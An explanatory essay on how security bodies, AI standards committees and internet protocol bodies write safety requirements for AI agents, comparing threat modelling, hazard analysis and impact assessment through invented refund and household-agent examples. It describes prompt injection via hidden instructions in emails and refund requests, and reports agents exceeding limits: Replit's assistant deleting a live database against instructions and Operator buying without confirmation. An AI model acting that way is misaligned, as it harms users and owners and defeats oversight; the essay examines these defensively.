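# Security bodies and dedicated AI bodies as sources of safety requirements for AI agents

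## What are safety requirements for AI agents, and which bodies write them?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software and tools that let it take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot can tell a traveller which trains run on Friday, an agent can also buy the ticket. Safety requirements for agents are written rules that the system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, must follow so that the agent's actions do not cause unacceptable harm. For example, a rule might limit the accounts an agent can open or require its operator to keep a working means of stopping it.

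Cybersecurity groups, committees and institutes set up for AI, and the organisations that develop internet protocols all write safety requirements for AI agents. The body that drafts and approves a requirement is its institutional home. These bodies differ in mandate, membership and method, and whether those differences shape the content of the requirements is an open question. Security groups start from the threat of attackers, which gives some reason to expect that they neglect human oversight and the effects of agents on people. But the same gaps could come from who takes part, what the sponsors asked for and who funds the work, in which case moving the work to another body would change little.

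### What can go wrong with an ordinary agent

An AI agent might manage a person's email and calendar and order their groceries. Both uses were already common enough in February 2026 for NIST, the US national standards institute, to mention them in its notice *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published that October by NIST, the NSA (the signals-intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), formally defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and can act on them by itself in pursuit of a stated goal. An agent usually consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. The household agent's tools are a mail account, a calendar and a shop's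 checkout with a saved bank card.

The three agencies use "SI agents", short for "super intelligence agents", to refer to the same systems as "AI agents". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

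Security means protection against an adversary. It fails if a stranger sends the household an email with hidden instructions to forward the owner's bank statements, and the agent obeys. Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. It can fail without any attack, for example when the shop declines the saved card and the agent pays with another card number it found in an old message.

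NIST, NSA and CISA make nearly the same distinction by defining two kinds of incident. A cybersecurity incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or breaks security law or policy. A control incident originates with the agent, which takes significant uninstructed actions that break limits its operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The bank statements case is a cybersecurity incident, because the agencies count an action that follows from an adversary's planted text as instructed. The borrowed card case is a control incident, and the agencies give unauthorised payments as an example of one. The two kinds can overlap, since an agent that breaks its limits may also break into someone else's computer.

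Safety is broader than both. If the owner asks for a tidy inbox and the agent deletes a notice from the landlord, the agent may have stayed within its limits and met no attacker, yet the owner could lose their home. Misuse is harder to classify, because there is an adversary, but one who uses the AI against somebody else. NIST's *AI Incident Response* workshop slides proposed one line of work on attacks against AI and another on harm from misuse and malfunction, which groups criminal use of an agent with the agent's own mistakes. Cyber agencies also deal with criminal use. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covered defensive guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued as AI-fuelled attacks became more pervasive.

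Two further terms can apply to both security and safety requirements. Under an oversight requirement, people must be able to understand, approve, correct or stop what an agent does. For example, the household agent could be required to have its owner confirm any purchase above €100. A value requirement concerns fairness, rights, autonomy or effects on people, beyond loss to the system's owner. It could forbid the agent to steer its owner towards products that earn its developer a commission, or to answer some correspondents more slowly because of their names. An agent can meet one kind of requirement without meeting the other. For example, it may treat everyone fairly but have no off switch, or be fully controlled by a landlord who uses it to turn away tenants of one nationality.

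The European and international committees on AI cover these subjects in separate documents. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, the European committee had separate drafts on human oversight, bias and cybersecurity in July 2026. The international committee had one project on human oversight, another on societal and ethical concerns, and a third on "AI-enhanced nudging", which resembles the problem of the commission-earning groceries.

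### How a text becomes a standard, and how a standard comes to bind

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer makes it binding. In standards drafting, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. "The agent shall obtain approval before any payment" is therefore a requirement. With "should" instead, it is guidance, and a developer can depart from it and still claim to follow the document. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, includes a notice about these verbs in its documents, such as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), and disallows "must" except in direct quotation.

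Procedures differ between bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds six broad stages common to all of them. Those of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, show where influence enters:

1. A proposal goes to a three-month vote of the national standards bodies on the relevant committee. A simple majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts.
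2. A working group writes drafts until its experts agree. They act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
3. The parent committee comments and votes on one or more committee drafts until it reaches consensus.
4. All national member bodies receive the draft for three months of comment and voting. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
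5. A final yes-or-no vote follows, lasting two months, with the same thresholds.
6. ISO publishes the text.

If 55 participating members all voted at the fourth stage, 37 would have to approve. If the world's national bodies cast 80 votes, 21 against would send the draft back. The fixed ballots take eight months, not counting drafting time. The voting thresholds protect against a standard that many countries reject, but they do little to add a subject that nobody in the working group raised. The small number of volunteers at the second stage therefore have a good deal of influence over what the standard covers.

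Government agencies can issue guidance through a much simpler process. The October guidance on control incidents, which contains ten voluntary practices from three agencies, needed no international ballot. Agencies sometimes seek public comment, as NIST did in November on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but they decide for themselves what to do with the comments.

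European law offers the clearest route for a voluntary standard to become nearly binding. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write standards that support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard then gives a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following it is treated as meeting the legal provisions the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company can comply by other means, but it then has to demonstrate compliance itself. This gives the maker of an agent that screens job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, a strong reason to follow the standard.

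Contracts can also leave a supplier with little choice but to meet requirements that are legally voluntary. A bank can refuse to buy an email agent from a supplier that has no information security certificate. An insurer can make cover conditional on particular controls, such as a second check on large payments.

### The bodies

The bodies fall into three groups. Those in the first four rows of the table protect systems against attack, the next three deal specifically with AI, and the last three look after shared protocols.

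| Body | Mandate | Members | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 27, of ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC | Security of information and IT; privacy | National standards bodies | International standards, some open to certification |
| ETSI's committee on securing AI | Defence of AI systems, and defence against hostile AI | Companies, governments, research bodies | European standards and technical specifications |
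| OWASP | Security of software | Open community, largely volunteers | Free guides and ranked lists of risks |
| National cyber agencies, such as CISA in the US | Defence of government and critical systems | Government staff | Guidance and alerts |
| SC 42, of ISO and IEC | AI in general | National standards bodies | International standards and reports |
| JTC 21, of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC | AI standards that support EU law and values | European national standards bodies | European standards |
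| Government AI institutes, such as CAISI in the US | Testing of advanced AI; guidance | Government staff | Evaluations and voluntary guidance |
| IETF | Internet protocols | Individuals; anyone may join | Numbered documents called RFCs |
| W3C | Web standards | Member organisations | Web standards called Recommendations |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Shared protocols and tools for agents | Mainly technology companies | Open-source code and specifications |

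SC 27 is the largest and oldest of the security standards committees listed here. It had 18 participating members in 1990 and now has 55, along with 39 observers and over 2,000 registered experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), its parent committee for information technology. ISO's official description of its scope includes mechanisms that protect the "accountability, availability, integrity and confidentiality of information". The scope also includes privacy and identity management, so SC 27's work extends beyond protection against hackers.

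ETSI's committee is harder to classify than its name suggests. Most of its work concerns attacks, and in January 2026 ETSI announced EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. But *TC SAI*, the committee's page, also lists societal security and safety among its areas of work, along with a document on preventing harm from generative AI. The group became a full technical committee in 2023 because its earlier type of group could not work on matters covered by a Commission request (ETSI, 2023).

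SC 42 was set up in 2017, and its programme covers ethical and societal concerns as well as data, testing and trustworthiness (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By July 2026 it had published 44 standards. JTC 21 has a more political brief, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* describes its task as serving European market and societal needs and underpinning EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values". Value requirements therefore fall within its mandate.

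The protocol bodies decide what agents can communicate to one another and to websites, though they do not usually write rules about harm. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, looks after the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. If a payment protocol has no place to record that a person approved a purchase, a later rule requiring every shop to check for approval will be hard to carry out.

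CAISI, the US centre, is a mixed case. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its new name in June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented it as "pro-innovation, pro-science". NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The emphasis does seem to have changed, but Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would still evaluate the safety of systems as well as their vulnerabilities.

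CAISI's work on agents has been largely about security. Its 2026 initiative promotes industry-led standards and open protocols, and the research it funds or conducts as part of that initiative is on agent security and identity. It then wrote the October guidance with two security agencies, under its newer name, CAISSI. A body set up for AI can therefore have a security body's agenda, so comparing the two kinds of body requires looking at their tasks as well as their names.

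### Five ways to judge a requirement's home

Five measures are useful for comparing security bodies and dedicated AI bodies as sources of safety requirements. The first is coverage of harms, meaning whether a document deals only with the planted email or also with the borrowed card, the deleted notice and the biased replies. A long list of subjects is weak evidence of coverage, since a document can name a harm without requiring anyone to act on it.

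A requirement is testable if two competent assessors would usually agree on whether an agent or its operator meets it. The October guidance includes practices at both extremes. An assessor can quickly check whether an agent's network access is restricted by a strict allowlist, which is a list of the only addresses it may reach. But assessors could easily disagree about whether an operator has followed the guidance to "abide by good engineering practices". Value requirements tend to be harder to test than security controls, though an oversight requirement such as "the owner can stop the agent within ten seconds" can be as testable as a firewall rule.

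Speed is the time from recognising a problem to having a usable text. JTC 21 has been slow by this measure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that JTC 21's parent bodies adopted in October 2025 to make key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In July 2026 the standard on quality management was out, but Portail Qualité still listed those on risk management, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity as under development.

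Adoption means that organisations use the text and change what they do because of it. SC 27 has an advantage in adoption that no AI committee can quickly match, because its information security management standard, ISO/IEC 27001, ranks third in ISO's survey of management system standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Certificates are only a rough guide to adoption, since a company can hold one and still run an agent carelessly.

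The last criterion is legitimacy, meaning whether the people who bear the consequences had a fair chance to shape the text. For the household agent, these people include the owner, the correspondents, the shop's staff and anyone whose data is in the inbox. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), the AI Act obliges CEN and CENELEC to take steps towards proper representation of stakeholders, and JTC 21 formed a task group on inclusiveness in response. People can also comment on European drafts without belonging to their national standards body, as the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, notes.

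Another clue comes from the lists of liaison organisations, which take part in a committee's work without a vote. For SC 42, ISO lists Consumers International, the same trade union confederation and UNESCO. SC 27's list has no union or consumer federation, but it includes the European Data Protection Board and the UN refugee agency. Being listed does not guarantee influence over a clause, and the criteria can also conflict. For example, JTC 21 was asked to save time on six of its most delayed drafts by handing them to a small group of experts who were already active. This is a sensible way to finish a text, but it does little to bring new people into the work.

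## What does a threat model catch, and what does it miss?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Security specialists usually start from one when they write requirements. Safety engineers tend to start from the losses they want to prevent, and people who assess effects on rights and values start from whoever the system might affect. These starting points lead to different requirements for the same AI agent, and each can leave out a loss that another would include.

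### A refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop's AI agent reads refund requests, looks up the orders and either pays or refuses. It handles 10,000 requests a month, averaging $80 each. Twenty contain planted instructions, such as hidden text telling the agent to pay $500 whatever the order says. Five of these succeed and get $500 each, so the shop loses $2,500. The agent also wrongly refuses 100 honest customers, who lose 100 × $80 = $8,000.

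The wrongful refusals cost more than three times as much as the attacks, but the shop has less reason to notice them because the $8,000 is still in its bank account, while the $2,500 lost to attacks is gone. Some of the refused customers will complain or shop elsewhere, but the agent's mistakes look like savings in the month's accounts.

The shop employs one reviewer, who checks 300 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. In 20 working days the reviewer could check 6,000 of the 10,000 requests, so the shop has to choose which ones to check. A random sample would be a poor choice because the reviewer would find only three wrongful refusals a day on average, and a successful attack about once every seven days.

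### Threat modelling

To build a threat model of the agent, an analyst first lists the assets to protect, which here include the shop's money, the customers' data and the agent's login to the payment system. The analyst then lists the attackers, most likely a fraudster who wants money and can write anything in a refund request. The next step is to find entry points, such as the request form, attached photos and the staff console, and then pick a mitigation for each route from an attacker to an asset.

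STRIDE is a widely known checklist for finding threats. *The Threats To Our Products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced it to Microsoft's product teams as a list of six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes how a team identifies the system's processes, data stores and data flows, and the outside parties that interact with it, then uses the six categories to derive possible threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each category with the security property that guards against it. These pairs might apply to the refund agent as follows.

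| Threat | Property at stake | Example | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fraudster claims a refund on somebody else's order | Login before any claim |
| Tampering | Integrity | Planted text leads the agent to record a $500 refund on an $80 order | Automatic check against the order |
| Repudiation | Nonrepudiation | A customer denies having received a refund | Protected log of payments |
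| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent reveals another customer's address | Access to the claimant's records only |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of fake claims delays the real ones | Limit on claims per account |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Planted text gets the agent to use a manager's override | No override among the agent's tools |

The analyst could write a requirement from this table: "The payment system shall reject any refund larger than the customer paid, and a person shall approve any refund above $200." An assessor could test both parts in an afternoon. Following the requirement would also take little time. If 50 requests a month exceed $200, approving them at 96 seconds each would take the reviewer 80 minutes.

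Threat modelling can therefore produce a good oversight requirement. But the reviewer sees only payments, and will never see the cases of the 100 wrongly refused customers, because a refusal moves no money and no attacker wants one.

Some mitigations could make things worse for these customers. Suppose the shop adds a filter that rejects suspiciously worded requests, and it prevents four of the five thefts, saving the shop $2,000 a month. If the filter also turns away 25 more honest customers a month, who together lose $2,000, the total loss is unchanged, but an analyst who counts only thefts would record a large improvement.

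The original threat modelling memo covers accidents as well as malice, so a focus on malice doesn't explain why threat modelling fails here. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on system resources, and reserved the word "attack" for the acts of a malicious intruder. Their examples include coding errors that corrupt data and a user who deletes sensitive files by mistake. The definition is more restrictive about what is harmed, since it counts only effects on "system resources", which they illustrated with files, registry keys and data in transit. A customer's missing $80 is none of these, so the definition excludes it, along with other losses to people outside the system.

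### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a search for the ways a system can cause harm, intended or not. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains in four steps.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything of value that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, including money, sensitive information and customer satisfaction. They then describe the hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and turn each hazard round to get a constraint.
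2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. They work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For the refund agent, the losses might be "the shop pays money it does not owe" and "a customer does not receive money the shop owes". The corresponding hazards are that the system pays an invalid claim and that it closes a valid claim without payment. Inverting the second hazard gives the constraint that the system must pay every valid claim.

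In the control structure, the shop's manager sets the refund policy, the agent applies it and the payment system carries out the agent's commands. Bad payments show up in the accounts, but feedback about bad refusals depends on customers complaining. The diagram alone reveals this gap, and Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need as a typical flaw found at this step.

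According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give a command that the situation needs, gives one that causes a hazard, gives one at the wrong time, or keeps one going for too long or too short a time. The agent could refuse a valid claim, pay a false one, pay before the returned goods arrive, or leave a customer's account frozen long after a fraud check. Because the list includes failing to act, the analysts will find the wrongful refusals even if they have no special interest in fairness or customer service.

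A natural requirement is that a person shall review every refusal before it becomes final. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 requests a month, including the 100 honest ones. At 96 seconds each, checking them takes just under 27 hours, which costs the shop about $800 at a wage of $30 an hour. If the reviewer recognises 80 of the 100 mistakes, the customers get $6,400 back.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to the design of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as it should, but its email to the colleagues reveals what the appointment is for, even though nobody has attacked the system.

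Doshi and colleagues identified the people with a stake in the agent, listed what each of them values, and defined a loss as harm to any of those values. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely information, so leaks and late notices both count as losses. From these losses they derived two requirements, which are to keep private details out of the notices and to notify all attendees promptly of any change. They then translated both requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule blocks emails containing data that is private to somebody other than the recipient, and another requires the agent to send each attendee one email after every change.

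The refund agent's customers need a rule that something must happen, which is less common in security work than a rule that something must not happen. Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model, in which a program searches all sequences of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the model covers a small agent with a narrow task. The researchers consider general-purpose agents hard to secure in this way because nobody can state precise safety requirements for them.

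They also warn against asking people to confirm too much, since frequent requests lead to habituation and fatigue. A reviewer at the shop, with 96 seconds per case and nine correct refusals for every mistake, may soon start agreeing with the agent by default, and the shop would still meet the requirement as written.

STPA depends on people in a more basic way. Its first step can include any loss, but only if a stakeholder or the management names it. If the shop's managers do the analysis alone, they may write down "loss of money" and "loss of reputation" but leave out the customers' $8,000. STPA is also a worst-case method and, unlike the risk formulas common for medical devices, does not weigh how likely a harm is. Analysts can rank the losses, but they need other evidence to learn that wrongful refusals are twenty times as frequent as successful attacks.

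### Impact assessment

Someone assessing the agent's effects on rights and values would start with the people affected. ISO (2025) describes the standard ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. According to IEC (2025), the standard is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and covers when in a system's life to carry out an assessment and how to document it.

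For the refund agent, the assessor would want to know who the 100 wrongly refused customers are. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests come from people writing in a second language, and 60 of the wrongful refusals are theirs. Their error rate is 60 / 2,000, or 3%, while the rate for everyone else is 40 / 8,000, or 0.5%. The agent is six times as likely to wrongly refuse a customer who writes in a second language as one who doesn't.

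A hazard analysis could easily overlook this difference, because each wrongful refusal is the same unsafe control action, whoever the customer is. If the shop had set a limit of 1% wrongful refusals, it would be exactly at that limit.

The assessor's requirement might read: "The operator shall compare wrongful-refusal rates between language groups every month, correct any large difference, and tell refused customers how to reach a person." This is a value requirement that includes some oversight, although here the customer, rather than the shop's manager, can start the correction. It is harder to test than a payment limit because competent assessors could disagree about what counts as a large difference. The shop also has to record each customer's language group, which a security analyst might well prefer it not to hold.

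Impact assessment can also miss harms such as the shop's $2,500 loss, because it looks for effects on individuals and society. Even if an assessor is worried about fraud, impact assessment, unlike STRIDE, provides no procedure for tracing how hidden text in a request form leads to a payment. The standard is also only guidance, so a shop that discovers the sixfold difference would not break a binding rule by ignoring it.

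### How agents fail when nobody attacks them

The 100 wrongful refusals are hypothetical, but researchers have measured how real agents behave without attackers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on twelve metrics of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The first version of the study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

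The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks that involve refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions, with the setting for random variation at zero wherever the model allowed it.

The researchers measured outcome consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes give (0.6)² = 0.36, and three give (0.2)² = 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

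The first version of the study understated consistency because its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87 across both sets of tasks. An agent can score high on consistency and still perform poorly. The least accurate agent succeeded in only 16.7% of its attempts but scored 0.80, presumably because it kept failing at the same tasks.

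Another page of the tracker, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, has separate scores for 13 agents on the airline tasks, ranging from 0.31 to 0.77. Each score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 26, which suggests that the scores come from the old formula. If so, the most consistent agent got the same result in all five attempts on 20 of the 26 tasks, and the least consistent did so on only 8.

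The researchers also tested whether agents can detect their own failures. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration means that the ratings match the success rate, so that about 80% of the tasks rated 80 are successes. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination means that an agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. The discrimination score is how often a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the 15 agents in the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeds in 80% of its attempts, scores only 0.54.

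Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had mostly improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was of little practical use, because keeping only a model's most confident cases gave results about as good as keeping a random selection.

These results matter for a popular oversight requirement, that an agent must refer cases to a person when it is unsure. If an agent's confidence is a poor guide to which cases it got wrong, the reviewer receives something close to a random sample and will miss most of the mistakes. The refund shop would do much better with a fixed rule that sends every refusal to the reviewer, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's ability to tell when it is wrong.

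Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks, although the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The study's listed rules on charges and refunds concern incorrect amounts, such as refunds larger than the customer paid. None of them covers refusing a valid refund, which would count as a failed task and lower the agent's accuracy but would not necessarily affect its safety score. Even a study that sets attackers aside can therefore define safety in a way that protects the company's money better than the customer's.

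The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers only two sets of tasks, each with one set of surrounding software, and a language model judged the violations. Newer models may do better. I expect the exact scores to become outdated quickly, but the distinction between being right on average and knowing when one is wrong should last longer.

In March 2026, Rabanser and four colleagues presented their findings to CAISI, whose inquiry into agent security already listed uncompromised models as a category of risk. They described a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. Princeton University's response classes this as a security vulnerability because the agent enforces access controls and policies inconsistently. It adds that existing cybersecurity frameworks do not fully address such risks.

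This was probably a sensible way to address a security inquiry, but it leaves out the harm that wrong refusals do to the customer. An agent that wrongly refused the same customer five times out of five would be consistent, so it would no longer have the vulnerability that the response describes, but the customer would be worse off.

### The agent as an untrusted insider

Security specialists can treat the agent itself as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might misuse legitimate access. This is a good reply to the criticism that they think only of outside attackers. They then only need to limit what the agent can do, and don't need to know whether it is malicious, confused or influenced by someone else's hidden text.

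Concern about damage by privileged users is at least as old as STRIDE. In addition to STRIDE's six categories, Kohnfelder and Garg listed the rogue administrator. They thought software could do very little against one, and observed that the damage is more often unintentional. They blamed the administrator's "godlike powers". An organization has an easier task with an agent, because it can decide which powers to give it.

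For the refund agent, the usual controls on insiders would be caps on each payment and on the daily total, a log that the agent cannot edit, and a quick way to withdraw its access. A $200 cap on each payment would stop a $500 payment whether the agent had misread a currency, followed an instruction planted by a fraudster, or behaved in a misaligned way, pursuing something that neither its developer nor its user intended.

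Real incidents support this argument. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An ordinary insider control could have prevented the damage in both cases. Replit's assistant could have worked without permission to delete the database, and a payment system can hold every purchase until the user confirms it.

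Security specialists can also use hazard analysis themselves. STPA-Sec extends STPA to attacks. Analysts identify losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as in STPA, but include deliberate acts among the possible causes. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) credits the method to Young and Leveson and describes it as focusing on controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats.

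With STPA-Sec, the shop's analysts would treat "the agent pays an invalid claim" as one problem with several possible causes, including a misread order and a planted instruction. They can address both with a single constraint that the payment system pays only if the order record, which the customer cannot edit, supports the amount. The wrongful refusals remain in the analysis, but the analysts must now also consider deliberate causes, such as a competitor sending the agent forged warnings about honest customers.

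STPA-Sec does not make threat modelling redundant. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) found that it identifies problems arising from design errors, software faults, human involvement and attacks, but has no threat model of its own. Analysts can use the threats they find with STRIDE as an input to STPA-Sec. Friedberg and colleagues developed a later variant, STPA-SafeSec, partly because the earlier methods did not consider security problems that have no bearing on safety.

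### Harms that leave confidentiality, integrity and availability intact

The insider argument works best when the agent does too much. It is less clear how the argument helps with an agent that refuses valid claims, since refusing is within the agent's permissions and takes nothing from the shop.

One option is for a security body to stretch the three traditional properties to cover the 100 wrongful refusals. In Microsoft's definitions, integrity means that only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that systems are ready when needed and perform acceptably. On a generous reading, marking a valid claim "refused" is an inappropriate change to the shop's data, and a refund service that turns away honest customers arguably doesn't perform acceptably.

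However, much now depends on the words "appropriate" and "acceptably", which a threat model doesn't define. Somebody has to decide which refunds are valid, and what error rate is tolerable and for whom. If the shop decides, it may find a 3% error rate acceptable for people writing in a second language.

A threat model would miss some other harms even on a generous reading. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to talk customers into taking a $60 voucher instead of their $80 refund, and 500 customers a month agree. Together they lose 500 × $20 = $10,000 a month, counting vouchers at face value. No data leaks, every record is accurate and the service is fast. The agent isn't an insider threat either, because it does exactly what its employer wants. An impact assessment would probably catch this, and so would STPA if a customer had helped write the list of losses.

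The law can sometimes make a customer's loss the company's loss too. In a Canadian case that Rabanser and colleagues describe, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said and ordered it to pay damages. After such a ruling, even an analyst who cares only about the company's assets has a reason to look for false promises. But this depends on customers being willing to sue, and few people will sue over $20.

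Threat modelling itself can also catch the vouchers if it is done from the customer's point of view, with the customer's money and time as the assets and the shop as the potential attacker. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo contains a precedent in "trust abuse", where a product from a trusted supplier violates its user's privacy, whether on purpose or not. But the people who commission a threat model usually own the system and have little reason to cast themselves as the attacker.

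Unintended discrimination is harder to fit into a threat model. Nobody wants the agent to treat people who write in a second language unfairly, so there is no attacker to describe. An analyst can still list customers' equal treatment as an asset and look for accidents that damage it, but that is effectively hazard analysis.

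## How did internet standards bodies treat security, privacy and human rights?

Threat models have trouble with discrimination because a system can treat people unfairly without anyone attacking it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has faced a version of this problem for three decades. It has addressed security, privacy and human rights in turn in its documents, the RFCs, and the three concerns fared very differently. Since the same institution handled all three, something other than the institution must explain part of the difference.

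### A compulsory section on security

RFC authors have had to write about security since at least 1993, when *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) required every RFC to include a section on the security considerations of its subject. Jon Postel edited the series, so anyone who wanted a document published had to comply. But the instructions did not say what the section should contain, and one line was enough. The security section of Postel's own memo is a single sentence, which states that the memo raises no security issues and refers the reader to a section on how to write an introduction.

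Ten years later, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) called the security sections written until then "relatively weak". It gave RFC authors a tutorial, writing advice, worked examples and a shared threat model.

The model assumes that an attacker on the network can read every packet and can remove, change or forge packets without detection. It also assumes that the computers at each end, the "end-systems", have not been compromised. Rescorla and Korver make this second assumption because protection is extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one of the ends, although a good protocol can limit the damage. They see a threat model as having two purposes, to identify the threats that matter and to rule out others.

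These assumptions suit a shopper who sends a card number to a shop, because encryption hides the number on the way and authentication confirms that the shop is the right one. They suit an AI agent less well. When a stranger emails hidden instructions to the household agent, the message can travel over an encrypted connection and arrive unaltered from its true sender. The protections on the channel all work, but the failure happens inside the agent, at an endpoint that is assumed to be sound. An agent that pays with the wrong card when nobody has attacked it is even further from what the model covers.

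The guidelines also discuss the security of systems, which Rescorla and Korver describe as keeping machines available to authorised users for the purposes their owners intend. The shop that has its agent persuade customers seeking refunds to accept vouchers would satisfy this description, because its owner intends the agent to do so.

Engineers in the IETF have questioned the assumption about the ends. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, considered the 2003 model still valid but no longer sufficient. They wanted designers to consider ends that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests differ from the user's. These categories would cover the voucher shop, and probably an agent that favours its developer's products. However, their text was an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which has no official standing.

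### Privacy as guidance, then surveillance as an attack

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's overall technical design, issued separate guidance on privacy in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013). The guidance is modelled on the security guidelines but covers more kinds of harm. Alongside surveillance and intrusion, it lists threats specific to privacy, such as secondary use, which means using data for another purpose without the person's consent. For example, a grocer that receives the household agent's orders could sell a list of customers who seem to be pregnant, which would be secondary use even though nobody broke into a system.

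They also separate attackers, who act without authorisation, from observers, who have at least tacit permission to see the data but can still threaten privacy. The grocer is an observer, and an observer may be the intended recipient. The distinction is useful for AI agents because they have legitimate access to most of what they could misuse.

The privacy guidance requires much less of RFC authors than the security rule does. Whether an RFC needs a privacy section depends on its content, and Cooper and colleagues give no directions for writing one. They also say that company practices, such as default privacy settings, are generally outside the IETF's work.

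The IETF soon took a much stronger position on surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by the US and British intelligence agencies. At their November meeting in Vancouver, IETF participants strongly agreed that such monitoring is an attack. The IETF formalised this decision in a document six months later. The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) reported on the document and noted that practically every layer of the internet's protocols dated from "a more innocent era".

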